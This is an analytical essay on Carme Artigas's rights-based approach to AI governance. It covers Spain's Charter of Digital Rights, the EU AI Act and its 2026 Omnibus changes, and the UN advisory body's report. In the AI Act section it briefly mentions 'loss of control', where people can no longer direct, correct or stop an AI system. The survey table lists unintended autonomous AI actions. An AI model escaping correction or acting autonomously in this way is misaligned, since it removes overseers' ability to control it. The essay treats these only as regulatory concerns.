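# Carme Artigas's rights-based "digital humanism" approach to AI governance

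## The argument and its first form in Spain's Charter of Digital Rights

Carme Artigas is a Spanish technology entrepreneur and former government official who helped negotiate the European Union's AI Act and then co-chaired the United Nations' advisory body on AI. She co-founded the big-data company Synergic Partners in 2006. Telefónica bought the company in 2015, and she stayed on as chief executive until the end of 2018, according to Euroamérica's *Carme Artigas* (2021). From January 2020 to December 2023 she was Spain's first Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, a post just below cabinet rank, and in her last months in office she led the EU Council's side in the final talks on the AI Act, according to *Carme Artigas*, a biography on the website of the bank Santander. She is now a researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center and an operating partner at the investment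 firm Nazca Capital, where she chairs the technology committee, according to Esteban García's interview *Carme Artigas* (2026) in the magazine Agenda Pública.

In every public post she has held, Artigas has argued that rules for AI should start from rights people already have. Those rights come from two bodies of law. Fundamental rights, such as dignity, privacy, equality and free expression, are guaranteed by a constitution or the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. International human-rights law consists of the treaties and declarations, starting with the Universal Declaration of 1948, that set out the rights states must respect and protect. The two share much of their content but differ in how they are enforced. A person in Spain can take a breach of a fundamental right to a Spanish court, but can't bring a case based on the Universal Declaration alone.

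Writers often classify this position as digital humanism, the view that human values should shape digital technology and that it should serve people, who stay responsible for decisions. Lingua (2024), in *Introduction*, an editorial in the Journal of Responsible Technology, finds the term first in the title of a 1995 article on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. The editorial also finds it in French work by Milad Doueihi from around 2011, where it meant the study of digital technology as a culture. The political sense came from the German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and, above all, from a 2019 workshop in Vienna. Its participants produced the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, which called for technology that supports democracy, inclusion and human rights. Prem (2024), in *Principles of digital humanism*, traces the movement to concern about how digitisation affects people and society.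 The term has no single agreed definition.

In Spain the usual phrase was "technological humanism". The business school Esade ran a forum under that name, and its director, José María Lassalle, described the idea as critical reflection that helps to design public policy and puts human dignity at the centre. Vázquez Galobart (2021), in *Technological humanism*, used "technological" and "digital" interchangeably for the forum. Artigas gave the forum's opening speech and also used the phrase in office, presenting Spain as "leading the debate on technological humanism" in PR Newswire's *Spain, worldwide pioneer on the protection of the citizens Digital Rights* (2020). But the 2025 essay that sets out Artigas's argument most fully never uses "digital humanism", and its key term is "digital citizenship". "Digital humanism" is best taken as a description of Artigas's position, not as Artigas's own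 name for it.

According to Lingua, feminist and decolonial critics of humanism object that the "human" of earlier humanisms was a Western man and that the definition excluded whole populations. Artigas's version is arguably less exposed to this objection than a purely philosophical one, because it takes its content from legal texts that already extend to everyone and does not need a theory of human nature.

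### The argument of the 2025 essay

The essay began as a lecture at ANDICOM, a technology congress in Cartagena, Colombia, in September 2025, and appeared in Telos, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica. Stripped down, it runs like this:

1. Human rights hold in whatever medium people use.
2. Most human communication now takes place in digital spaces.
3. Those spaces are therefore a new public space, and people in them need the same legal and ethical guarantees as in physical ones.
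4. Rights on paper are not enough. They have effect only where people can enforce them.

The opening premise rests on Article 19 of the Universal Declaration, which protects free expression through any medium. In 1948 that meant print, radio and public speech, but nobody thinks the right is limited to those. The point is hard to dispute for expression because the article explicitly covers all media. Other rights, such as privacy and equality, have no such clause, so the general claim also needs the premise that a right belongs to the person and not to the place where the person happens to be. The essay takes this for granted. Spain's Charter of Digital Rights had already stated it four years earlier, holding that the person's dignity is the only source of rights and that a new technology cannot be one.

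Few would dispute that communication has moved online, so the argument depends on the demand for "the same guarantees". That demand is easy to apply when a tax office moves its counter to a website, because the state owes citizens the same things in both places. It is harder to apply to a social network, which belongs to a company, because constitutional rights mainly bind the state. Artigas sees this difficulty. The essay describes a structural imbalance of power between citizens, states and technology companies, and in a talk at the Universidad de Burgos she said that large companies now decide more about citizens' lives than states do. She calls the open question one of method: how to carry universal principles into a medium marked by speed, scale and algorithms that stand between people. The essay poses that question well but does not work out which duties the companies would then have.

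Artigas argues that enforcing digital rights requires institutions able to supervise, clear complaint procedures, and a civic culture that treats these rights as a natural extension of human dignity. She draws on Eleanor Roosevelt, who held that human rights begin in small places close to home and mean little anywhere if they mean nothing there. Artigas counts the devices people carry and the algorithms that filter what they see among today's small places. She includes civic culture alongside institutions because a generation for whom data extraction is normal may not notice a loss.

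The opposing view, which Artigas considers dominant, is that Europe and others must deregulate to compete. She answers that the technological future is a matter of political choice and that whoever sets the standards holds power. Her answer addresses sovereignty but largely leaves open the economic claim that regulation slows growth.

### What the Charter contains

The first attempt to put these ideas into an official text was the Charter of Digital Rights, a non-binding Spanish government document of July 2021 that restates existing rights for digital settings. Artigas's department started the work and promoted the result, but an expert group under the jurist Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo wrote the text. The group included five rapporteurs, twelve further experts and representatives of two ministries and the data protection agency. According to a footnote in Gobierno de España's *Carta de Derechos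 Digitales* (2021), the members did not agree on every point.

A first public consultation opened in June 2020. A second, on the full draft, ran until 4 December, according to Cities for Digital Rights' *Second public consultation of the Charter of Digital Rights in Spain*. In *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, a study for a judges' training course, the constitutional lawyer Cotino Hueso (2024) counts more than 250 contributions. The government also had a budgetary reason to finish, since adoption met a milestone in Spain's plan for EU recovery money, as the prime minister's office noted at the time (La Moncloa, 2021).

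The Charter has 28 articles in six blocks. The first covers freedoms, including data protection, the use of pseudonyms and a right not to be tracked and profiled. The second covers equality, including internet access and the protection of minors. The third covers participation in public life, and the fourth covers work and business. The fifth deals with particular settings such as health, AI and neurotechnology (devices that read or influence brain activity), and the short sixth block deals with guarantees. Article I states that the rights in the Universal Declaration, the Spanish Constitution, the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU Charter and the treaties Spain has ratified apply in digital environments. This is in effect the opening premise of Artigas's essay.

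Article XXV, on AI, is barely half a page long. It first sets general aims for AI, which must centre on the person, pursue the common good and do no harm. It then requires developers and users of AI systems to guarantee non-discrimination in decisions, data and processes. The wording is weaker on transparency, explainability, traceability and human oversight, with only a promise that an unspecified party will establish "conditions" for them. The last paragraph gives people a right to request human supervision and intervention, and to contest automated decisions that affect them personally or financially.

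The Dukakis Institute's *Spain launches digital charter for AI* describes a November 2020 draft that included a right not to be subject to an AI decision unless a law allowed it, a duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and a ban on AI that manipulates people's will where fundamental rights are at stake. Article XXV as adopted contains none of these. The Charter still bans manipulative profiling elsewhere, but only for minors.

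The Charter's Article XXV adds modestly to existing law. Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means when the effects are legal or similarly serious. Cotino Hueso finds that provision unclear and of doubtful effect, and values Article XXV for adapting it to AI and adding human supervision. However, the GDPR already lets people obtain human intervention and contest the decision in some of the cases where it allows full automation. Article XXV also omits the condition that the decision be "solely" automated, so it could arguably cover cases in which a person genuinely weighs the software's proposal before deciding, which Article 22 does not cover.

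The Charter goes further on the state's own use of AI. Under Article XVIII, public offices should tell the citizens they deal with what data a system uses, its margin of error, and whether it decides or only advises. They should also give reasons in plain language, including when an official departs from the system's proposal. People make discretionary decisions unless a law provides otherwise, a rule that Cotino Hueso calls a "reservation of humanity". Cotino Hueso also ranks Article XVIII as a whole among the Charter's most innovative contributions.

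### Did laws follow from it?

Article XXVIII, the Charter's entire enforcement clause, commits the government to take appropriate measures, within its powers, to make the text effective, but gives nobody grounds to sue. The Charter alone therefore doesn't satisfy Artigas's own fourth step. Artigas concedes this, placing the Charter's importance less in its legal force than in its use as a conceptual framework. The essay also makes a stronger claim, that the Charter served as the foundation for specific laws on work and on algorithmic transparency. This claim can be checked by comparing the dates of the Charter and those laws.

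| Date | Text |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2020 | Decree-law on remote work |
| November 2020 | First full draft of the Charter |
| 11 May 2021 | "Rider law" on delivery platforms (decree-law) |
| 9 July 2021 | Law 10/2021 on remote work |
| 13–14 July 2021 | Government adopts and presents the Charter |
| 12 July 2022 | Law 15/2022 on equal treatment |

The claim that the Charter served as a foundation for legislation does not hold up well for work. Spain's best-known rule on workplace algorithms is in the rider law, named after food-delivery couriers and first issued as a decree. It obliges companies to tell workers' representatives the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm that affects working conditions or access to a job. Article XIX of the Charter, published two months later, sets out the same duty in almost the same words, which suggests that the drafters took it from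 the law. They also cite both remote-work texts as law already in force. The draft Charter had been public since November 2020 and may have influenced the negotiations over the rider law, but that would fall well short of making it the law's foundation. Parliament passed the rider law again as an ordinary statute in September 2021, after the Charter, but the duty was already in the decree.

Artigas has a better case on transparency. Article 23 of Law 15/2022 names the Charter, along with the national AI strategy and European initiatives, as the framework in which public authorities should favour algorithms that reduce bias and allow transparency and accountability. The Charter therefore influenced binding law within a year, but only weakly, because authorities need only "favour" such mechanisms, and only where technically feasible.

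### What the critics said

The most probing criticism came before adoption from the Comité de Bioética de España (2021), which advises the state on the ethics of medicine and biology and which the government had consulted. The committee welcomed the project but objected that the draft treated the digital environment as neutral, good or bad depending on how people use it. It argued that companies had designed that environment, and that many authors think they did so to extract data and predict behaviour. A different design was possible in the 1990s but did not prevail.

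If that is right, a list of individual rights will not address the problem. The committee complained that the draft placed controls on public authorities and duties on parents and teachers, but no responsibility on the companies whose designs cause the trouble. Parents cannot guarantee that a child will use devices in a balanced way when the child can simply enter a false age. Consent does not help much either. The draft protected a person's identity from manipulation "against the will of the person", and the committee asked whether manipulation becomes acceptable once someone clicks "agree", often without understanding the terms or having any real alternative. It argued that such a charter could even do harm by lending legitimacy to the present design.

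This objection concerns the weak point in the argument from "the same guarantees", and the final text does little to address it. Article II keeps the phrase about the person's will. The draft said that digital development *had to* keep human dignity in view, while the final Article I says that the authorities *will promote* this. Article XX adds that companies must respect people's digital rights, but only "as the legislation requires", so their legal obligations stay the same.

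The committee's second worry was rights inflation, meaning that the more rights a state proclaims, the less each is worth, especially if nobody can enforce them. It also observed that people who want no limits on technology invoke rights too, in the name of freedom. The Charter is less open to the criticism about inflation because it expressly disclaims any intention to create new fundamental rights. Cotino Hueso explains that this restraint is sound because an existing right comes with its existing guarantees. Someone whom an algorithm discriminates against can go to court under equality law without waiting for a judge to recognise a "digital" right.

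Cotino Hueso criticises this restraint. Because the Charter has no legal force, it could have been a wish list that pointed courts and legislators to solutions for gaps in the law. Instead it "fell short", since statutes or court rulings had already settled most of what it contains. Its remaining value is like that of a code, in that it gathers scattered rules into one ordered text. Portugal had enacted its own charter of rights for the digital age as a statute two months earlier, though Cotino Hueso thinks the Spanish text goes deeper.

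The Charter may end up having more influence abroad than at home. On 25 March 2023 the heads of state and government of the Ibero-American community, which joins Spain, Portugal and Andorra with Latin American countries, adopted a Charter of Principles and Rights in Digital Environments. Artigas presents it as an extension of the Spanish approach, with more on connectivity, digital education and sustainability. Cotino Hueso is certain that the Spanish text influenced it but finds nothing in it that goes further, which is unsurprising given how many governments had to accept it. The essay also lists Latin American laws that give substance to the same principles, among them Mexico's law against sharing intimate images without consent and Chile's constitutional protection of mental privacy. These two laws show that other countries had reached similar conclusions, but both date from 2021, so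 they are not evidence of the 2023 charter's influence.

Spain needed other instruments for enforcement. The national AI strategy of 2020 was mostly about investment and skills, though when the government presented it at Esade, Artigas insisted that development proceed "under ethical principles and with guaranteed social rights". The Spanish AI supervision agency, set up by the government in 2023, comes closer to the supervising institutions that the essay calls for. According to Global Legal Post, its mission is to reduce significant risks from AI to people's safety and fundamental rights. The agency is meant to check compliance with duties set by the AI Act, not the Charter.

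## How the AI Act turns rights into levels of risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and it introduced the binding duties that the Charter of Digital Rights lacked. It binds companies as well as public bodies, and Article 2, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends it to outside suppliers that sell into the Union. Its broad definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output. According to eucrim's *AI Act*, the negotiators aligned this definition with the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Identical duties for every system it covers would be unworkable, so the Act relies on risk-based regulation, in which duties grow with the harm that a use of a technology could do.

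### Sorting uses by harm

The Act classifies AI systems mostly by how they are used, and much less by how they work inside. Face-matching software that unlocks its owner's phone is subject to almost no duties. The same software is high-risk when police run it over recorded footage, and usually illegal when they run it live in a public square. The relevant harms are those to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a use's risk level depends partly on its threat to rights.

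Article 5 bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and systems that read emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and added two more bans, which apply from 2 December 2026.

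High-risk systems are legal, but only under set duties. Article 6(1) covers AI that serves as a safety component in a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an independent safety check. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. Article 6(3) lets a supplier exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

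Below this level, Article 50 sets transparency duties. Chatbot suppliers must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine, suppliers of systems that generate synthetic images or text must make sure the output is marked, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Everything else, including spam filters and video games, belongs to what the European Commission calls minimal risk, a tier that no article defines. The only duty at this level is a general one on staff training, though Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

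### Models with no single use

Sorting by use does not work for a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The same language model may suggest recipes and rank job applicants. If the law imposed duties only once a model was put to a high-risk use, they would all fall on a downstream company that did not train the model and cannot inspect how it works.

Articles 51 to 55 therefore regulate the model's maker directly. Under Article 53, the maker must document the model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Makers of models with systemic risk must also meet Article 55's requirements on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity.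 Systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights, but also dangers that a list of rights would not obviously cover, such as loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The makers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine makers since August 2026.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, scores the applicants and passes the best twenty to a recruiter. Point 4 of Annex III covers software used to analyse and filter job applications and evaluate candidates. According to the Act's preamble, such tools can affect people's careers and livelihoods and repeat old patterns of discrimination. The seller can't use the opt-out in Article 6(3), because scoring a person's suitability for a job is profiling. A tool that only converted CVs into a common format might qualify for it.

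The maker, or "provider" in the Act's vocabulary, has most of the work:

- run a risk-management process throughout the product's life (Article 9);
- check the training data for gaps and bias (Article 10);
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12);
- give the employer usable instructions and design the tool so that a person can oversee and override it (Articles 13 and 14);
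- reach a suitable level of accuracy and security (Article 15).

The maker then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the product in an EU database. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an external assessment.

The employer is the "deployer". Under Article 26, it must follow the system's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell workers' representatives and applicants that it uses the system. Article 86 lets a rejected applicant ask what part the tool played in the decision. An employer that uses a general chatbot instead of a specialist product to rank CVs may have more duties, because Article 25 can turn a company that gives a system a new high-risk purpose into its provider, with all the provider duties listed above.

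Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which they write down, before first use, who could suffer harm, how, and what they will do if that happens. It binds only public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that uses AI to screen CVs must do the assessment, and so, on the wording of the article, must a private hospital. An ordinary private employer need not, so the requirement leaves out most of the labour market. The GDPR will often require such an employer to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which covers some of the same ground.

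### The bargain of December 2023

That gap resulted from negotiation. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required nearly every deployer of an Annex III system to carry out the assessment, while the governments' text did not include it. Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the governments sit, in the second half of 2023, so Artigas had to negotiate a deal.

The final talks took 37 hours, according to The Irish Times' *EU agrees ‘historic’ deal with world’s first laws to regulate AI* (2023). Daily Times' *Europe reaches a deal on the world’s first comprehensive AI rules* lists generative AI and police face recognition among the points of controversy. On generative AI, France, Germany and Italy had pressed the Spanish presidency to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the matter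 in the opening 22-hour session and that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Artigas said afterwards that France and Germany supported the text.

Policing went differently. The table sets Parliament's position of June 2023 and the governments' position of December 2022 beside the final law.

| Subject | Parliament | Governments | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public | Complete ban | Ban with broad exceptions | Ban, except to find certain victims and missing people, stop grave threats, or locate suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime |
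| Identification from recorded footage | Ban, unless a court approves it for a serious crime | High-risk, no ban | High-risk, with approval by a court or a public authority |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, at borders, at work and in education | No ban | Ban at work and in education only |
| Predicting who will offend | Ban | High-risk, no ban | Ban only if based solely on profiling or personality |
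| National security | No general exemption | Exempt | Exempt |

The governments did make concessions. Their text had allowed police to search live for suspects in any of the 32 offences on the European arrest warrant list, subject to a minimum sentence, and the final list is half as long. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The governments also won some less visible points. Article 46 lets police start using a high-risk system in an emergency before anyone has authorised it, and Article 49 puts police and migration systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

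Artigas described the result in the Council's press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), as "an extremely delicate balance" between boosting innovation and "fully respecting the fundamental rights of our citizens". The two phrases are hard to reconcile, because a balance between innovation and rights implies some sacrifice of both. Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights partly resolves this by allowing limits on most rights if they are lawful, necessary and proportionate and leave the core of the right intact. An exception for finding a kidnapped child may well pass that test. The exemption for national security is harder to defend on that basis, because it removes a whole field from the Act regardless of whether each use is proportionate.

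Artigas negotiated for the presidency on a mandate from the member states, which included exceptions to rights protections that Parliament wanted to keep intact. The policing rules are therefore poor evidence of what Artigas would have written alone. Artigas also shouldn't get sole credit for the Act's stronger protections, since Parliament had demanded several of them against the governments' position.

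### Are rights thresholds or weights?

Some critics think the problem is the risk-based approach itself, not just particular exceptions. The digital-rights group Access Now argued in 2021, before the Commission published its proposal, that the EU should base AI regulation on rights rather than risks, because people's rights hold however small the risk. The law professor Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), adds that regulators who focus on risk tend to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom ask whether it should be used at all. Risk regulation also works poorly for harms that can't be quantified, as is often the case with indignity and unequal treatment.

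Article 9 of the Act gives this objection some support. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, and the provider initially judges what is acceptable. This is ordinary engineering when the risk is that a machine overheats, but it is much odder to call some remaining discrimination acceptable. An applicant whom the CV tool rejects because of her ethnicity is fully wronged, however rarely the tool makes that mistake.

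Defenders reply that the risk thresholds are based on rights. The Act bans some practices because they violate fundamental rights, and the Commission may add a use to Annex III only if it threatens safety or rights at least as seriously as the uses already there. Defenders can also point out that the Act supplements older law. According to its preamble, classifying a use as high-risk does not make it lawful, so the rejected applicant can still sue under equality law, and a provider's view of acceptable risk is no defence to that claim.

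This reply seems right about the CV tool, where strong law already exists and the Act adds prevention. It is less convincing for policing. Rights explain why face recognition was discussed at all, but governments and Parliament bargained over how much of it to allow, and no right dictates the threshold of sixteen kinds of crime they agreed on.

### Are the duties too heavy?

Industry, by contrast, objects that the Act demands too much. In *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's lobby group, asked lawmakers to postpone the high-risk duties quickly and then take more time to review the Act's structure. It was concerned with makers of machinery, medical technology and industrial software, many of which must already comply with product-safety law and fear doing the same work twice. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also finds overregulation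 and excessive demands on high-risk systems.

Artigas argues that rules create the confidence on which adoption depends. In Newsbook's *Hay que garantizar que los beneficios de la IA impacten* (2024), she says that the Act gives consumers and citizens certainty, and that more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, have followed Europe's path. The last claim is overstated, since China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the Act was final, and the US Congress has passed no general AI law.

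The argument from certainty is better, but events have weakened it. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply arrived late, and so did many of the national authorities. The European Parliament and Council concede in the Omnibus that these delays made compliance more expensive than expected. Part of the burden therefore came from uncertainty about the duties, which Artigas had said the law would remove. Nobody can yet measure whether trust in regulated AI brings in enough business to pay for the paperwork, because the high-risk duties have never applied.

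### What the Digital Omnibus changed

They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Euronews (2025) gave the analysis of CVs as its first example of a use that would gain time. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. These are the dates as they now stand:

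| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including CV screening (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |
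| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

De la Serna (2026) observed in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that the transparency duties began on time while people lost, for now, the protection against tools used in employment and migration. The loss could be permanent for some products, because Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Soares (2026) warned in April, in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that postponement would widen this gap, and the final text keeps the rule. The exemption covers every copy of a given model if at least one was on sale before the deadline. A company that launches a CV screener in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk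 duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Frequent updates will probably bring many products under those duties, though the exemption also gives makers a reason not to update.

The Omnibus removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk regime, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safety requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The future rules must cover record-keeping, so they should eventually deal with that case. But the provisions that the Commission must carry over do not include Article 26, which requires employers to tell workers about the system.

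Other changes are milder. Employers and providers must now "support" AI literacy among their staff, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level. Suppliers that use the Article 6(3) opt-out must still register. The Commission had proposed dropping this requirement, and BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argued for keeping it. But suppliers no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons for opting out, so outsiders will find it harder to challenge a doubtful exemption.

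The additions include two real protections: bans on AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the law if its system is made for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the supplier has no reasonable safeguards. The preamble justifies the bans by weighing victims' dignity and privacy against free expression and the freedom to do business, which is fairly pure rights-based reasoning. Another addition lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This promotes equality but weakens privacy somewhat, and BEUC had asked for stronger safeguards.

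Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found that industry called the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far. Raposo dismisses the Omnibus changes as mostly cosmetic. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *Fewer rules, more innovation?*, disputes the claim by Ana Gallego, the Commission's director-general for justice, that the core of the rights remains intact and only procedures are under review. Gallego's distinction is hard to maintain for high-risk systems because the protection consists largely of procedures, namely logs, documentation, oversight and notice to the people affected.

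Public statements by Artigas on the Omnibus are hard to find. The closest is an October 2026 interview with Esteban García, in which Artigas rejected the idea that Europe cannot regulate the technology companies it depends on, pointing out that it also depends on energy companies and regulates them. This is an argument against the view that Europe is too weak to make rules, but it does not address how long those rules can be delayed.

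## Human-rights law as the common ground in the UN report

The EU can apply the AI Act to an American or Chinese company that sells in Europe, but not to what that company does in Kenya or Brazil. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights doesn't bind those countries either. Outside Europe, the argument from existing rights has to be based on law that other states have already accepted, and international human-rights law is the only real candidate.

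Human-rights law gives states some common ground, but they have accepted it unevenly. Every UN member has ratified at least one of the core human-rights treaties. However, the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, have each ratified a different one of the two main covenants. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, which covers privacy and free expression, but has only signed the one on economic, social and cultural rights. China has done the reverse. Both have ratified the convention against racial discrimination, which bears directly on a biased hiring tool. The Universal Declaration covers all these rights but is not a treaty.

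### The advisory body and its mandate

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations. Artigas, then in the Spanish government, co-chaired it with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher; and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on extinction risk.

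The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI could analyse and recommend but not make rules. Its mandate called for a first report on the options by the end of 2023 and a second in 2024, which could include a detailed plan for an international AI agency. Between the two reports, members held 18 expert sessions with more than 500 participants and received over 250 written submissions. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point, so it is weak evidence of what Artigas herself thinks.

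*What Global AI Governance Must Do*, a Project Syndicate article, is closer to Artigas's own view, though she signed it with Bremmer and two other colleagues. It appeared on 21 December 2023, the day the interim report came out and less than two weeks after Artigas had closed the deal on the AI Act. The four called the efforts of the G7, the EU and the United States encouraging but observed that none was universal, and that a handful of chief executives in a few countries drove the technology while most of the world had no voice. They concluded that "only one institution has the inclusive legitimacy needed", meaning the UN.

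The final report has figures to support this complaint. It covers seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries, all rich, had joined every initiative, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

### Five principles

The interim report set out five principles for any new international institution, and the final report repeats them:

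1. AI governance should include everyone and benefit everyone.
2. It must serve the public interest.
3. It should develop together with the governance of data.
4. It must be universal and networked, and rest on cooperation between governments, companies and civil society.
5. It should have its anchor in the UN Charter, international human-rights law and other agreed commitments, such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

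Human-rights law comes last on the list, alongside two other anchors, one of which, the development goals, is not law. The principle doesn't specify which anchor should prevail when a government defends intrusive surveillance as a help to development. The body partly answered this elsewhere in the report, where it put human rights "at the centre of AI governance" and described them as applying to all its recommendations.

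During the consultations, the fifth principle won the strongest support from every group, including governments and companies. Bremmer and colleagues had already limited the anchor to commitments "where there is a broad global consensus". The principle may have won this support partly because it requires states to do only what they have already promised.

There is also a practical case for relying on older law. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 27 UN-related instruments that were not written about AI but may apply to it, and 23 of them are binding. None of the 29 AI-specific instruments it found is binding. Any legal obligations today therefore come from the first group, which includes the treaties on discrimination, torture and children's rights.

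### Which recommendations need human-rights law

| Recommendation | Main task | Place of human-rights law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Yearly report on what AI can do and its risks | Not in the recommendation; the explanation calls it a "compass" for defining risks |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Twice-yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society | Participants share practices that further all human rights |
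| 3. Standards exchange | Register of definitions and technical standards | None |
| 4. Capacity network | Training, computing power and data | Officials learn to govern AI in ways that further human rights |
| 5. Global fund | Money and computing for countries that lack them | None |
| 6. Data framework | Common rules on the origin and use of training data | "Rights-based accountability" across borders |
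| 7. AI office at the UN | Support for the other six | None, though the UN human-rights office could lend staff |

Most of this plan could work without the fifth principle. A scientific panel can measure what models do, and a fund can pay for computers, without referring to any treaty. The dialogue depends much more on human-rights law, because governments comparing their policies need an agreed standard for what makes a policy good. Even there, the recommendation is only that governments share good practice, and it gives no one the job of judging bad practice.

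The data framework has a similar limit. The body specified that it would neither create new data rights nor "prescribe how existing rights apply internationally". Spain's Charter of Digital Rights also said it created no new rights. But the framework would leave open the difficult question about training data, which is how existing privacy rights apply when a company in one country collects the data of people in another.

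### Risk according to who is vulnerable

The advisory body asked who could suffer harm, where, and who should be accountable for it, whereas the AI Act starts from how people use a system. The body considered listing every AI risk "a fool's errand" and grouped the possible victims under four headings: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment.

Under the AI Act, the CV-screening tool is one high-risk system with one set of duties. In the UN classification, it appears under individuals, because it affects access to jobs, and again under society, because it may disadvantage a whole group. Predictive policing threatens the presumption of innocence, and face recognition threatens privacy. The UN report discusses children separately, including proposals by participants in the expert sessions for mandatory impact assessments and a right to disengage from the technology.

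This approach can identify people whom a list of uses misses. It also counts "underuse of AI" as a risk, so a country without the computing power to benefit from the technology is vulnerable too. However, the classification has no thresholds, so a government can use it to identify who may be at risk, but not to decide how much testing to demand or when to ban something. Many of its entries, such as dependence on foreign technology and energy consumption, are also not straightforwardly matters of human rights, so lawmakers would need more than the "compass" to deal with them.

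To see what specialists feared, the office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries between 13 and 25 May 2024. Some 71% were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. They also rated 14 particular harms, including these:

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
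| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Human-rights violations | 61% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |

The figure for human-rights violations probably understates the concern, since discrimination and mass surveillance are also violations but were listed separately. Women rated human-rights violations 4.12 on a five-point scale and men 3.49, the widest gap between the sexes on any of the 14 items. Respondents from outside the UN's Western group of states were more worried than Western ones about unintended autonomous actions, which is evidence against the idea that only rich countries care about that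 risk.

These numbers represent a network more than a profession, because the organisers chose invitees from their own contacts and those of the advisory body, then added people from regions with few respondents. Half the sample came from the Western group. The answers are also old for this field, as the 18 months ended in November 2025.

### Why there is no AI agency

In 2023 several prominent people wanted an international agency for AI modelled on the one for nuclear energy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that by March 2024 the search for a single institution had faded because the problems and actors were too varied and the geopolitics too complicated. The UN body similarly judged that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little desire for an expensive new organisation. Those consulted also pointed out that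 such powers would need treaty obligations first.

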